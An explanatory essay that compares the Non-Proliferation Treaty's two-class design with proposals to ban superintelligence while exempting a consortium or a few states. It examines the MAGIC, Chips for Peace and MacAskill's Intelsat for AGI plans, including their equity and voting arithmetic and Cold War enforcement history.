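# Unequal bans: the Non-Proliferation Treaty and proposals to exempt a few developers from a superintelligence ban

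## What the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids, and to whom

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check compliance with it. *Legally bound*, an explainer Liou wrote for the IAEA, counts 191 parties and divides them into two classes. The treaty forbids 186 of them to make or acquire nuclear weapons. The other five, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, already had nuclear weapons when diplomats finished the text, and no clause requires them to give up these weapons by any date.

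A prohibition regime is a set of international rules and institutions that forbids an activity and enforces the ban. The term goes back to *Global prohibition regimes* (Nadelmann, 1990), which studied how states came to outlaw piracy, slavery, drug trafficking and the hijacking of aircraft. Those bans apply to everyone. The NPT is an unequal ban, a prohibition that lawfully exempts some states or bodies, and its critics call it a discriminatory regime. A possessor is a state that may keep what the ban forbids to others.

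The treaty's design matters again because some politicians now want to ban a technology that does not yet exist. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported in September that bills in the United States and the United Kingdom seek to outlaw superintelligent AI, amid fears that increasingly powerful systems will escape human control. A national law binds people in only one country, so an effective ban would need other states to join. The ban could bind all states equally, or it could allow an exempt developer, a state or group of states that may do the AI work forbidden to the rest. An exemption would create a second treaty with two classes of member, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

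### A date that sorts the parties

The rest of the treaty depends on the definition in Article IX, which counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state. The date fell eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature, so no government could rush to test a device in time to qualify. A state's conduct, its size and its neighbours' consent do not affect its status.

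The treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state also covers states that have not joined. According to the party list in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), China and France acceded only in 1992, so for the treaty's first twenty-two years two of the five nuclear-weapon states had no obligations under it. A state that first tests a device after the cut-off date cannot gain that status. When India and Pakistan tested nuclear devices in 1998, the UN Security Council recalled that neither could be a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined, and they could do so only by renouncing nuclear weapons.

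In Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand over nuclear weapons, or control of them, to anyone, and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make or obtain one. In Article II, the other parties promise not to receive such weapons, make them, acquire them in some other way or seek help in making them. Article I does not limit the five states' own arsenals. Its ban on assistance covers only help to non-nuclear-weapon states, so it does not stop one nuclear-weapon state from helping another design a warhead.

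Article II forbids the weapon itself, but a state can get a long way towards one without having it. Under Article IV all parties keep an "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, provided that they respect Articles I and II. Enrichment, which raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, makes fuel for power stations and, carried further, material for bombs. A threshold state is one that could build nuclear weapons and has not done so. Iran's programme is a disputed case. Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* reported in October 2026 that Iranian law allows enrichment to 60 per cent, compared with roughly 90 per cent for weapons-grade material and far less for ordinary reactor fuel. Iran's government maintains that the programme is peaceful.

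### Inspections that bind one class

Article III obliges every non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards, which are IAEA inspections and accounting to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The safeguards cover all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities, wherever it is. The agency's board approved a standard form of comprehensive safeguards agreement in 1971, and Finland brought the first one into force a year later. Since 1997 the agency has also offered an additional protocol, which lets inspectors enter any building on a nuclear site at short notice and take environmental samples. By the IAEA's count, 138 states had both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol in force on 30 June 2025, while three non-nuclear-weapon parties still lacked the comprehensive agreement that the treaty requires.

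The five nuclear-weapon states have no such obligation. Each has signed a voluntary offer agreement, under which it lists civilian facilities and the IAEA picks some of them to inspect. According to *IAEA safeguards*, by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the offers were meant partly to calm fears that inspection would put the nuclear industries of non-nuclear-weapon states at a disadvantage. The British agreement lets the government withdraw facilities or material from safeguards for national security reasons.

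The five have opened only a few sites to inspection. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese information site, used the IAEA's annual report for 2022 to list the facilities under safeguards in the five. The list includes one storage facility in Russia and one in the United States, a power reactor and an enrichment plant in China, three plants in France, and an enrichment plant and two stores in the United Kingdom. Inspections there can confirm that civilian material stayed civilian, but they do not cover the five's warheads, which are lawful. In a working paper for the treaty's 2026 conference, the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties, a caucus made up largely of developing countries, complains that further safeguards would burden states that have already "renounced the nuclear-weapon option".

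One paragraph of Article III binds both nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states. It forbids any party to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for producing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the material is under safeguards. A state that wants a nuclear industry but cannot build every part of it at home therefore has a practical reason to let inspectors in. The condition does not apply to sales to the five nuclear-weapon states, because it covers only supplies to non-nuclear-weapon states.

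### What the five owe in return

Article IV affirms the right to peaceful nuclear energy and obliges all parties to share equipment, materials and knowledge as fully as possible. Article V is less well known but closer to the AI proposals, because it has an exempt group do something forbidden to the others on their behalf. In the 1960s engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions for large excavations such as harbours, but an explosive made for this is, for practical purposes, a bomb. The drafters therefore left such devices to the nuclear-weapon states, which promised to share the benefits with everyone else. They were to do so through an international body in which non-nuclear-weapon states had adequate representation, at a price that excluded the cost of research and development. Interest in civil nuclear explosions later died away.

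The most important promise is Article VI, a single sentence in which each party undertakes to negotiate in good faith on measures to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament under international control. It sets no deadline or warhead limits and provides for no inspectors. The duty falls on "each of the Parties", though only five of them have nuclear weapons to give up. Because the duty is only to negotiate, it is very hard to name a day on which a state broke Article VI, whereas a state breaks Article II on the day it builds a bomb.

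The five nuclear-weapon states have resisted specific commitments to disarm. Under Article VIII, the parties hold a Review Conference every five years and seek a final document by consensus. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that at the conference that ended in May 2026, the five argued with one another over arsenals and testing but worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists among the deletions the principle that indefinite extension of the treaty does not imply indefinite possession of the weapons. The conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, though the dispute that prevented agreement was over Iran.

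### Amending the treaty and leaving it

Non-nuclear-weapon states outnumber the five nuclear-weapon states by 37 to one, but they cannot remove the exemption on their own. An amendment under Article VIII needs a majority of all the parties, or 96 of 191, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's Board of Governors when the proposal is circulated. The five therefore have a permanent veto, while other Board members have one only as long as they hold their seats. The same groups must then ratify the amendment before it takes effect, and it binds only the states that ratify it. The treaty text in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, contains no amendment, only a note on how long the treaty lasts.

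Article X gave the treaty a first term of twenty-five years, after which a conference would decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. On 11 May 1995 the parties chose to extend it indefinitely, which made both the ban and the nuclear-weapon states' exemption from it open-ended. The non-nuclear-weapon states thereby lost their only real leverage, the possibility of a shorter extension.

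Any party may still leave the treaty if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice, with its reasons, to the other parties and to the Security Council. All parties formally have the same right to withdraw, but the council's five permanent members, each with a veto, are the same five states that may keep nuclear weapons. North Korea announced its withdrawal on 10 January 2003, but the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* still includes it among the 191 parties, with a footnote, so the figure of 186 non-nuclear-weapon states is approximate. Iran's parliament put withdrawal on its agenda in October 2026, and the foreign ministry responded that Iran would meet its obligations for as long as it remained a party.

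### Four ways to write a ban

The table compares the NPT with three other designs that diplomats have tried or proposed. The designs differ in who may hold the restricted item.

| Design | Example | Who may hold or do it | What the others accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one exempt | Biological Weapons Convention (1972); Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Nobody; states with stocks must destroy them | The rule that binds everyone |
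| Named possessors | Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Five states, by a cut-off date | Full renunciation, with inspections |
| Unequal quotas | Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | All five signatories, in different amounts | A smaller fleet |
| International monopoly | Baruch Plan (1946), never adopted | One international body | The end of national programmes |

The naval treaty limited the total tonnage of battleships in the ratio of 5 each for the United States and the British Empire, 3 for Japan and 1.75 each for France and Italy, so all five could keep some battleships. Grievances under such a treaty are about rank and proportion, and negotiators can at least bargain over a ratio, which they cannot do over a date in the past.

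The Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations, went furthest. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, groups it with other early proposals for nations to surrender the technology to an international organisation, which would control the raw materials and have a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. All states would eventually have had the same status under the plan, but the Soviet Union rejected it as a way of preserving American dominance in the meantime.

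### What a ban on superintelligence would restrict

Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field, though definitions differ in how high they set the bar. Hatz defines it as intelligence surpassing that of humans, while Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, a 2026 news report on demands in the US Congress for a ban, describes a self-improving AI that far surpasses the best human minds across virtually all domains. A ban would apply sooner under the lower bar. Under either definition, lawyers would lack a test as clear as the one in Article IX, which was whether a state had set off a nuclear explosion. That is an unambiguous physical event, and by 1968 everyone knew which five states had done it. No comparable event marks the arrival of superintelligence, and people who fear losing control of the system would consider a ban that waited for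 proof too late.

A workable ban would therefore have to target the steps that lead to superintelligence, chiefly large training runs. Developers train a model by feeding it enormous quantities of text and other data and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. A frontier training run, one at or near the largest scale yet reached, occupies many thousands of specialised chips in large data centres for weeks or months. Chips are the part of this process that governments can control. Hatz describes proposals that treat them much as the nuclear regime treats fissile material (the uranium and plutonium used in bombs), as a scarce input whose supply chain a few governments could control. Nadelmann's study offers a reason to focus on chips, because it finds that a prohibition's success depends partly on how vulnerable the activity is to enforcement, whatever the commitment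 behind the ban.

Hatz lists the limits of the comparison that critics raise most often. Nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology, whereas AI is useful across the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, and private companies do much of the development. A ban on superintelligence would thus need an equivalent of Article IV that leaves hospitals, factories and universities free to use lesser AI. It would also produce threshold states, with the chips and engineers to pursue superintelligence if they left the ban.

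The NPT's drafters tolerated weapons that five states already had, because nobody knew how to make those states give them up. An exemption from a superintelligence ban would instead permit a developer to build something that nobody has built. If negotiators chose that developer by a criterion modeled on Article IX's cutoff date, such as how much computing power a state held on a certain day, they would reward whoever had raced hardest. They would also start a new race if the date became known beforehand.

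A superintelligence ban could exempt an international consortium, a few states, or nobody. Several states would own or govern the consortium, which would have the sole right to develop the most advanced AI, along the lines of the Baruch Plan. It might include most states or only a dozen, and a member with one vote in fifty may feel nearly as excluded as a non-member. If the ban exempted a few states, they would probably be the ones already ahead, and the rest would renounce frontier training runs as the 186 renounced the bomb. Hatz notes that proposals for a "club" of technologically advanced states draw the criticism long made of the nuclear regime, that they divide the world into strata. Exempting nobody, as with chemical weapons, removes the grievance about rank but leaves every state, including the strongest, without a technology it may badly want.

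Under either of the first two, the excluded states would have to let inspectors into their data centres, do without certain chips, and trust foreigners with a technology that could outmatch their armies and economies. People disagree about what terms, if any, would lead these states to accept the exemption. Some think compensation would persuade them. Others think pressure from the strongest powers would work better, expect resistance because the arrangement would be unjust, or would rather exempt no one.

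## First view: states will accept an unequal ban if they are compensated

The best-known defence of the nuclear treaty's division of states into two classes is *NPT: The Logic of Inequality*, a 1985 article by the American political scientist Joseph Nye. He argued that most states are safer under an unequal ban than they would be if nuclear weapons spread, and that the inequality is tolerable as long as the states that have the weapons accept limits on what they do with them. Several proposals for governing advanced AI follow the same reasoning but add compensation for the excluded states, which would give up the technology and receive a share of what it produces.

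### Why a state might prefer the inequality

Nye returned to the subject after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which had agreed in 1994 to return the Soviet warheads on its territory in exchange for assurances about its borders. The invasion could suggest that Ukraine should have kept the warheads, but Nye (2022) argued that, over time, effective limits on the spread of nuclear weapons serve every country better than a bomb of its own would.

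He gave his reasons in the same article, *Will the Ukraine War Fuel Nuclear Proliferation*. If new possessors are more likely than old ones to use the weapons, even by accident, then they and their neighbours become less secure in the "valley of vulnerability", the period between starting a weapons programme and having an arsenal that can survive an attack. As arsenals multiply, crises become harder to manage and controls harder to agree on. States that never wanted a weapon bear these risks too. A government deciding whether to join the ban therefore has to consider that, without it, its neighbours may also build bombs.

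Bass (2020), in *Just and Unjust Proliferation*, saw little force in the usual complaint that it is hypocritical to let five states have the bomb and deny it to the rest. He pointed out that decent societies let only licensed doctors prescribe morphine, and nobody objects unless the rules are arbitrary or unfairly discriminatory. The complaint also assumes that the bomb is worth having. Bass asked readers to imagine that the United States and the Soviet Union had kept the bomb from other countries for openly racist reasons and then destroyed each other in the Cuban missile crisis. The survivors would feel more relief than outrage. But his standard for acquiring nuclear weapons also counts against most existing arsenals, and he thought all nuclear-armed states had a duty to work towards disarmament.

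Whether an excluded government will accept an unequal ban depends largely on how it ranks the possible outcomes. Nearly all say they would most like a world without nuclear weapons. Nye ranks the unequal ban second and the general spread of nuclear weapons last. Bass describes critics of the regime who reverse those two, because they think the worst outcome is to lack the weapon while a rival or a dominant power has it. New Zealand, which has no nuclear-armed enemy, can easily accept Nye's ranking. India had good reason to reject it, having lost a war to China in 1962 and seen China test a bomb two years later.

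The record fits Nye's ranking reasonably well. Bass recalls that in 1963 President Kennedy feared fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. But the low number does not show why governments held back, since cost and alliances could also explain their decisions.

### What Nye asked of the possessors

Nye's defence holds only if the nuclear-weapon states meet certain conditions. Nye (2005) wrote of "moral conditions that underlie the NPT bargain" and asked these states to keep reducing the role of nuclear weapons and to refrain from new programmes that suggested they might use them. In his view, Article VI, the promise to negotiate on disarmament, did not require prompt disarmament unless that would make the world more stable, and he thought the conditions for this did not yet exist.

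In Diplomatic Courier's *Is Nuclear War Inevitable*, Nye drew five maxims from the just war tradition, a long-standing body of thought about when and how states may fight. The first is that self-defence is a just but limited cause. The other four are that governments must never treat nuclear weapons as normal weapons, must minimise harm to innocent people, should reduce the risk of nuclear war in the near term, and should rely less on the weapons over time.

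These conditions restrict the possessors and benefit the excluded states by lowering the chance of war. The material compensation comes from the treaty's promise of help with peaceful nuclear energy. Nobody outside the five nuclear-weapon states can enforce the conditions. In *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, Nye noted that Russia made nuclear threats to deter Western responses to its invasion of Ukraine, and he traced the practice back to Khrushchev. Such threats do not affect Russia's status as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty.

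The argument needs two changes to apply to AI. First, a state that gives up the most advanced AI may lose medicines, industries and income as well as a weapon, so it would need more compensation than a state that gives up the bomb. Second, the exempt developer would have to offer excluded countries safety as well as money. In Bass's thought experiment the countries without the bomb survive, but if an exempt developer lost control of a superintelligence, the excluded countries would suffer too, although they had no part in the decision to build it.

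### A single developer and a moratorium elsewhere

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed giving one international consortium a monopoly on advanced AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The consortium's members would enforce a global moratorium on all other training runs above a set amount of computing power. They suggested a limit of 10^24 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), given the computing power developers were using in 2023. Cloud-computing companies would refuse larger runs, member states would verify one another's enforcement, and export controls would keep AI chips, their designs and the machines that make them from states that stayed out or cheated. The consortium would lower the limit as better methods let smaller runs achieve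 more.

The consortium would also work under restrictions. Its staff would begin with models comparable to the largest then available and try to build versions they could prove safe. They would move on to more capable models only if they succeeded, and would otherwise stop and wait for new evidence. The NPT puts no such limit on the five nuclear-weapon states.

All member states would share the benefits as compensation. Hausenloy and colleagues expected the first benefits to be scientific, perhaps medical discoveries from narrow systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. The consortium could give this knowledge to every member, since sharing it with one more country costs almost nothing. Later, if the staff judged general-purpose systems safe enough, members would divide the economic gains equitably, though the paper has no formula for this.

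The paper recommends broad participation in the moratorium, with membership open to every state, but limited access to the laboratory doing the most advanced research, because every additional person with access increases the danger of a leak. A member without researchers in the laboratory would be in much the same position as a non-nuclear-weapon state, bound by the ban and entitled to some of the proceeds.

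Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address whether a moratorium is politically feasible or what laws would enforce it. They sketch one route, in which the United States and a few other countries that oversee most advanced AI development impose national moratoriums and then build a treaty on them. One of their precedents is the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The protocol gave developing countries more time but gave no country an exclusive right to the banned chemicals, so it is weak evidence that states would accept a monopoly. *Taking control* (2023), a later paper, pairs the same consortium with a global cap on computing power, so that its researchers could work without a race. Neither paper explains why a government that expected to do well in the race would agree to stop.

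### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a bargain without a monopoly. The name echoes Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, and the design borrows loosely from the NPT and the IAEA. Members would regulate AI developers at home to a common safety standard, share the benefits of AI, and together stop non-members from developing or acquiring high-risk systems. The United States and its allies could exclude a state that refused, because they dominate the supply chain for advanced chips. Membership would be open to most states willing to accept the terms.

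O'Keefe explicitly describes the benefits as compensation for the burdens of regulation and non-proliferation. States that stood to gain most from AI would have to contribute, and recipients could choose among subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity to run them, training for their own experts, and cash. He concedes that some people in the Global South think programmes such as the IAEA's have fallen short of their promises, so he wants recipients to say what would attract them and to help design the package from the start.

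He also points out that in every scheme of this kind, a state that received chips or a copy of a powerful model could leave the agreement and keep them. The benefits that would help a poor country most, such as its own computing capacity, are therefore also those that make it easiest to break the ban. Cash and access to a model on someone else's computers avoid this danger but leave the recipient dependent on the giver. O'Keefe calls for technical and political tools that would solve both problems at once, but he does not have them.

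### Intelsat for AGI

In January 2026, Will MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, proposed a version of the bargain with specific numbers. He called it "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out the plan and ends with a draft treaty in plain English. MacAskill describes it as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong, but they are specific enough to check. According to Forethought's overview of the related papers, *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the plan gives other countries real influence over a small number of decisions and lets the United States run the project day to day.

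Nine countries would found the project. Five of them, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share sensitive intelligence. The other four, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan makes most of those chips, but MacAskill leaves it out to improve the chance that China will join. He does not make China a founder because he presumes the United States would refuse. China and Taiwan could join later, as could other governments and large companies.

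Members would promise not to train any model with more than 10^27 operations unless the project approved and could check that the model was not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. This limit is a thousand times higher than the one Hausenloy and colleagues suggested in 2023, so it would leave far more AI work legal. But the project could change the limit, so non-members would have no say in how much the ban covered.

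The project would hire one or more companies, fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and eventually build superintelligence. MacAskill wants it to have a large lead so that its developers could slow down or pause at dangerous moments. Nye asked countries with nuclear weapons to rely less on them over time, whereas the project's founders would be acquiring an increasingly powerful technology.

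The project would have shareholders, as a company does. The United States would own 52 per cent of the equity and the other founders 15 per cent. The project would reserve 10 per cent for countries in good standing and sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages to other countries, companies and individuals. These figures add up to 100 only if the 15 per cent is the total for all eight other founders, an average of less than 2 per cent each. The draft does not specify how they would divide it.

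A non-member would be in good standing if it had verifiably not trained a model above the limit without permission and had not attacked members, by computer or otherwise. In return it would get:

- a fraction of the project's profits;
- paid access to the models that the project chose to open up, and the right to trade in products developed by AI;
- a promise that the project would not use AI to violate its sovereignty or persecute people on its soil;
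- a "fair share of newly-valuable resources", which the draft does not define.

Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade. MacAskill thinks the benefits are fair, but he also wants them to give non-members less reason to steal the models, race or threaten war. The draft lists the right to buy frontier chips only among the benefits of membership, so even a compliant non-member could not expect to build up its own computing power. This is stricter than the NPT, which lets a country without the bomb enrich its own uranium under inspection.

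### What India and Fiji would receive

Countries in good standing would share the reserved 10 per cent of the equity, with half divided equally and half by population. Suppose 190 countries qualify, with about 8.2 billion people in total. Each country would get 5 ÷ 190, or about 0.026 per cent of the equity, from the equal half, whatever its size. India, with about 1.45 billion people, would get another 5 × 1.45 ÷ 8.2, or about 0.88 per cent, for a total of about 0.91 per cent. Fiji, with about 900,000 people, would get almost nothing for its population and end up with about 0.027 per cent.

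If the project distributed a trillion dollars of profit in a year, India would receive about $9.1 billion, or roughly $6 per person. Fiji would receive about $270 million, or $300 per person. The American share would be $520 billion, or more than $1,500 per person, although the United States would have paid for its equity and non-members would not have to pay for theirs under the draft. The half of the pool divided equally among states is thus worth a lot per person in very small states but little in populous ones, which are more likely to have the means to break the ban.

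The draft is unclear on whether members could also draw on the reserved equity. If the nine founders did not draw on it, India's share would rise to about 1.0 per cent, and if China also lost its good standing, to about 1.2 per cent. Because the pool stays at 10 per cent, each country that accepts the bargain reduces the payment to all the others. Reserved equity alone would not give India a seat on the governing board, because MacAskill gives seats only to countries that account for more than 1 per cent of the investment.

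### Whether the United States could decide alone

Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have on its own. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. The draft lists nine kinds, including which company builds AGI, when to deploy a model, whether a non-member is in good standing, and whether to amend the treaty.

Votes are allocated by equity, except that companies may own shares but not vote. The draft does not specify whether two-thirds means two-thirds of all equity or only of the equity that carries votes. It also does not specify whether the reserved shares carry votes, but it lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which suggests that they do not. The table shows how much the reserved shares' voting status matters if only voting shares count toward the two-thirds.

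| Who votes | Total voting shares | American share of the vote | Two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shares, with countries buying the whole 23% | 100 | 52% | No |
| Countries buy the whole 23%; reserved shares do not vote | 90 | 58% | No |
| Companies buy the whole 23%; reserved shares vote | 77 | 68% | Yes |
| Companies buy the whole 23%; reserved shares do not vote | 67 | 78% | Yes |

With 52 points, the United States could decide alone whenever the voting shares totaled 78 or fewer. If reserved shares had no votes, companies would only need to buy 12 of the 23 points on sale for that to happen. The project would sell those points in stages, so the United States would probably start with two-thirds of the vote and lose it only if other countries bought enough. If two-thirds meant two-thirds of all equity, the United States would always need partners, but the nine founders together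 would hold 67 points (52 plus 15), enough to pass any major decision against every other country.

MacAskill's main proposal also requires at least two-thirds of the founding members to agree to a major decision. With nine founders that means six, so the United States would need the support of five of the other eight, however many votes it had. Any four founders could block a decision, so the four chip-making countries could do so together. The United States would keep its own veto, because the other shareholders could not reach two-thirds of the votes without it.

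The draft treaty omits this condition and requires only two-thirds of the vote. If companies held enough shares, the United States could amend the treaty by itself, or remove a country from good standing and so end its compensation. Adding the founders' test would solve that problem for the eight other founders. India and Fiji would still have no vote unless they bought shares or the reserved shares turned out to carry votes.

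### Locks on the data centres

MacAskill proposes safeguards beyond votes to restrain the United States, because it would host half of the project's data centres and could seize them once AGI existed. The founders would host the other half. The data centres would have kill switches, and the leaders of all the founding members would have access to them. If technically feasible, the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, would also be encrypted and each founder given a part, so that decrypting them would require the agreement of at least two-thirds of the founders.

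The proposal does not specify whether one leader could use a kill switch alone. If one leader could, New Zealand could halt the largest industrial project in the world, and so could anyone who coerced New Zealand. If the founders had to act together, the switch would be much less useful in a sudden seizure. Splitting the weights might not prevent a seizure either. A model needs its decrypted weights to run, so a government that took over a data centre while the model was running might not need the other founders' parts. The draft treaty includes neither safeguard and covers only the location of the computing power.

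The draft also names no body to verify that non-members keep to the limit, and it has no withdrawal clause. It describes itself as an interim arrangement and requires a definitive one within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. It does not say who would negotiate that arrangement, and by then the founders might already control the most powerful technology in existence. It is also unclear whether non-members could still rely on any of the promised benefits.

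### The injustice that MacAskill concedes

MacAskill admits that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" and says he is not happy about it. He accepts it because it may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control of AGI, when the alternative is a single nation making all the decisions. He gives the United States a majority for the same reason, since it already dominates AI and he does not expect it to join a project it cannot mostly control. He thinks a project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate but less feasible, and he worries that it would make more concessions to authoritarian governments and get stuck in the Security Council.

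He also tells other countries to compare the offer with what would happen without it. If the United States built AGI alone, they would have little control over the technology or its benefits, and at worst they would lose all power over their own affairs. Compared with that, India's 0.9 per cent and a promise to respect its sovereignty are a gain. A government that thinks it could persuade the United States not to build superintelligence at all would instead see the 0.9 per cent as compensation for accepting a danger that nobody needs to create.

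## Second view: an unequal ban depends on the strongest powers agreeing to impose it

MacAskill's plan goes into most detail on what each country would receive. Other scholars, mostly historians and political scientists who study the Cold War, focus on what the strongest countries want. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty held because the American and Soviet governments both wanted it and pressed their allies and clients to sign, and that fairness to the other signatories was secondary. If they are right, the prospects of a superintelligence ban depend more on relations between the United States and China than on the terms offered to India or Fiji.

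### Why each superpower needed the other

The American political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman made this argument in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). They combined the two usual explanations of the treaty, each of which they thought incomplete. One explanation was that the treaty was a grand bargain, in which most states gave up the bomb in return for the promises on civil energy and disarmament. The other was that it was a cartel that the superpowers forced on everyone else. Coe and Vaynman combined these in a game-theoretic model, which describes mathematically how governments choose when the best choice for each depends on what the others do.

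Their reasoning starts with the states that have no bomb. Most of these comply without much pressure because they prefer an unequal ban to a world full of nuclear-armed states, as in Nye's ranking. A few want the bomb whatever the wider consequences, and they can spoil the ban for everyone, because the others abstain only as long as they expect not to fall behind their neighbours. Hal Brands, one of four scholars who discussed the article in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017), identified this expectation as crucial. Somebody therefore has to stop these few from getting the bomb, and in the 1960s only the superpowers could.

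Neither superpower wanted to do this alone. Coercing a determined state takes money and diplomatic favours, and sometimes loses an ally's goodwill. If the United States had carried the whole burden, the Soviet Union would have benefited without contributing. The Soviet Union could also have armed a client with nuclear weapons while American pressure kept West Germany from getting them. Julia Macdonald, another of the reviewers, reports that the article gives both reasons for collusion, sharing the burden and protecting each superpower from exploitation by the other.

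The two governments mainly hoped to gain control over their own allies. Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers could have pushed for a treaty as early as the 1950s, but each then saw advantages in letting certain clients have the weapon. The Soviet Union helped China's bomb programme until 1959, and the United States began to share weapon designs with Britain in 1958. Then newly armed allies became troublesome. France tested a bomb in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966. China broke with the Soviet Union and tested in 1964. This experience made both superpowers more willing to take on the burden of enforcement. Coe and Vaynman call their understanding collusion because they reached it in private, sometimes disguised it, and shifted the burden onto certain other states.

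To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose that a working ban is worth 60 points to each superpower and that the burden of holding back one determined state is 10 points.

| Determined states | Total cost of enforcement | Net gain to one superpower that enforces alone | Net gain to each if they share the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 10 | 35 |
| 10 | 100 | −40 | 10 |
| 20 | 200 | −140 | −40 |

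With ten determined states, the ban is worth having only if the superpowers share the burden of enforcing it. With twenty, even two superpowers would give up. Compensation can reduce the number of determined states. If a generous offer of civil technology cut it from twenty to five, the ban would become worth enforcing. But an offer could not replace enforcement, because a state that accepted it would reconsider once an unrestrained neighbour started a weapons programme.

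### How good the evidence is

To test the theory, Coe and Vaynman used archives and historians' work to trace how the superpowers negotiated the treaty, including their joint drafting of its text, and how they enforced it. They also used a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or comply with it. If the theory is right, both superpowers should have responded to suspicious activity and pressed reluctant states to accept the regime, and neither should have helped or reassured a state seeking nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman report that the record supports these predictions. Leopoldo Nuti, an Italian historian who criticised much else in the article, agreed that it offers abundant evidence of the superpowers colluding after they had settled the wording of Article I.

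The article also makes the larger claim that the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, which earlier studies had not found. This claim follows from the model and is harder to check, because nobody can observe how many states would have built bombs without the treaty. The data could also understate the effect of enforcement, because a government that dropped its plans at the first hint of pressure may never have done anything that would be recorded as a failure to comply.

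Nuti disagrees about the motive. He accepts that French and Chinese defiance influenced the superpowers, but he thinks Soviet nuclear strength influenced them more. While the Soviet Union could barely reach American territory, the United States could accept the risk of sharing control of some weapons with its European allies. Once Soviet missiles could destroy American cities, an ally able to launch nuclear weapons on its own might drag the United States into a war it could not survive. The crises over Berlin and Cuba made this danger clear to both governments, and the Soviet Union feared a West German bomb more than any other. Nuti quotes a document from the work of the historian Balazs Szalontai in which a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations explained that "the treaty is directed against the FRG" (West Germany). The diplomat added that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious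 international tension.

Soviet behaviour fitted that remark. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the Soviet government did not criticise it. West Germany had by then signed the treaty, and a nuclear India might help to balance China. American governments made similar exceptions. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, they needed Pakistan's help. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, later said of American objections to the Pakistani programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being". Nuti concludes that the superpowers could pursue non-proliferation only when they had nothing more urgent to deal with.

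The two accounts of motive imply different conditions for the United States and China to agree on an unequal AI ban. On Coe and Vaynman's account, they would have to learn from experience that allies with very advanced AI are a nuisance. On Nuti's, they would have to come to fear what the technology could lead each of them to do to the other.

### What the United States was willing to pay

Francis Gavin, an American historian, studied the tools of enforcement in *Strategies of Inhibition* (Gavin, 2015). He uses "inhibition" to mean efforts to slow, halt or reverse the spread of nuclear weapons, and to limit the damage when those efforts fail. He argues that for seventy years this was a driving aim of American security policy, separate from containing the Soviet Union and promoting open markets. This aim explains why American governments put so much effort into restraining friendly countries.

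*To Stem the Tide* (2015), a shorter essay Gavin wrote during the debate over that year's nuclear deal with Iran, lists the tools for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They include treaties, norms, security guarantees, conventional arms sales, export controls, sanctions and the threat of force. American officials used several of them together. They threatened West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan with pariah status if they built the bomb and rewarded them with protection if they did not. They also worked with the Soviet government to create the IAEA, shared intelligence with it about states that might build a weapon, and even asked it to join in military strikes on China's young nuclear programme, though the strikes never took place.

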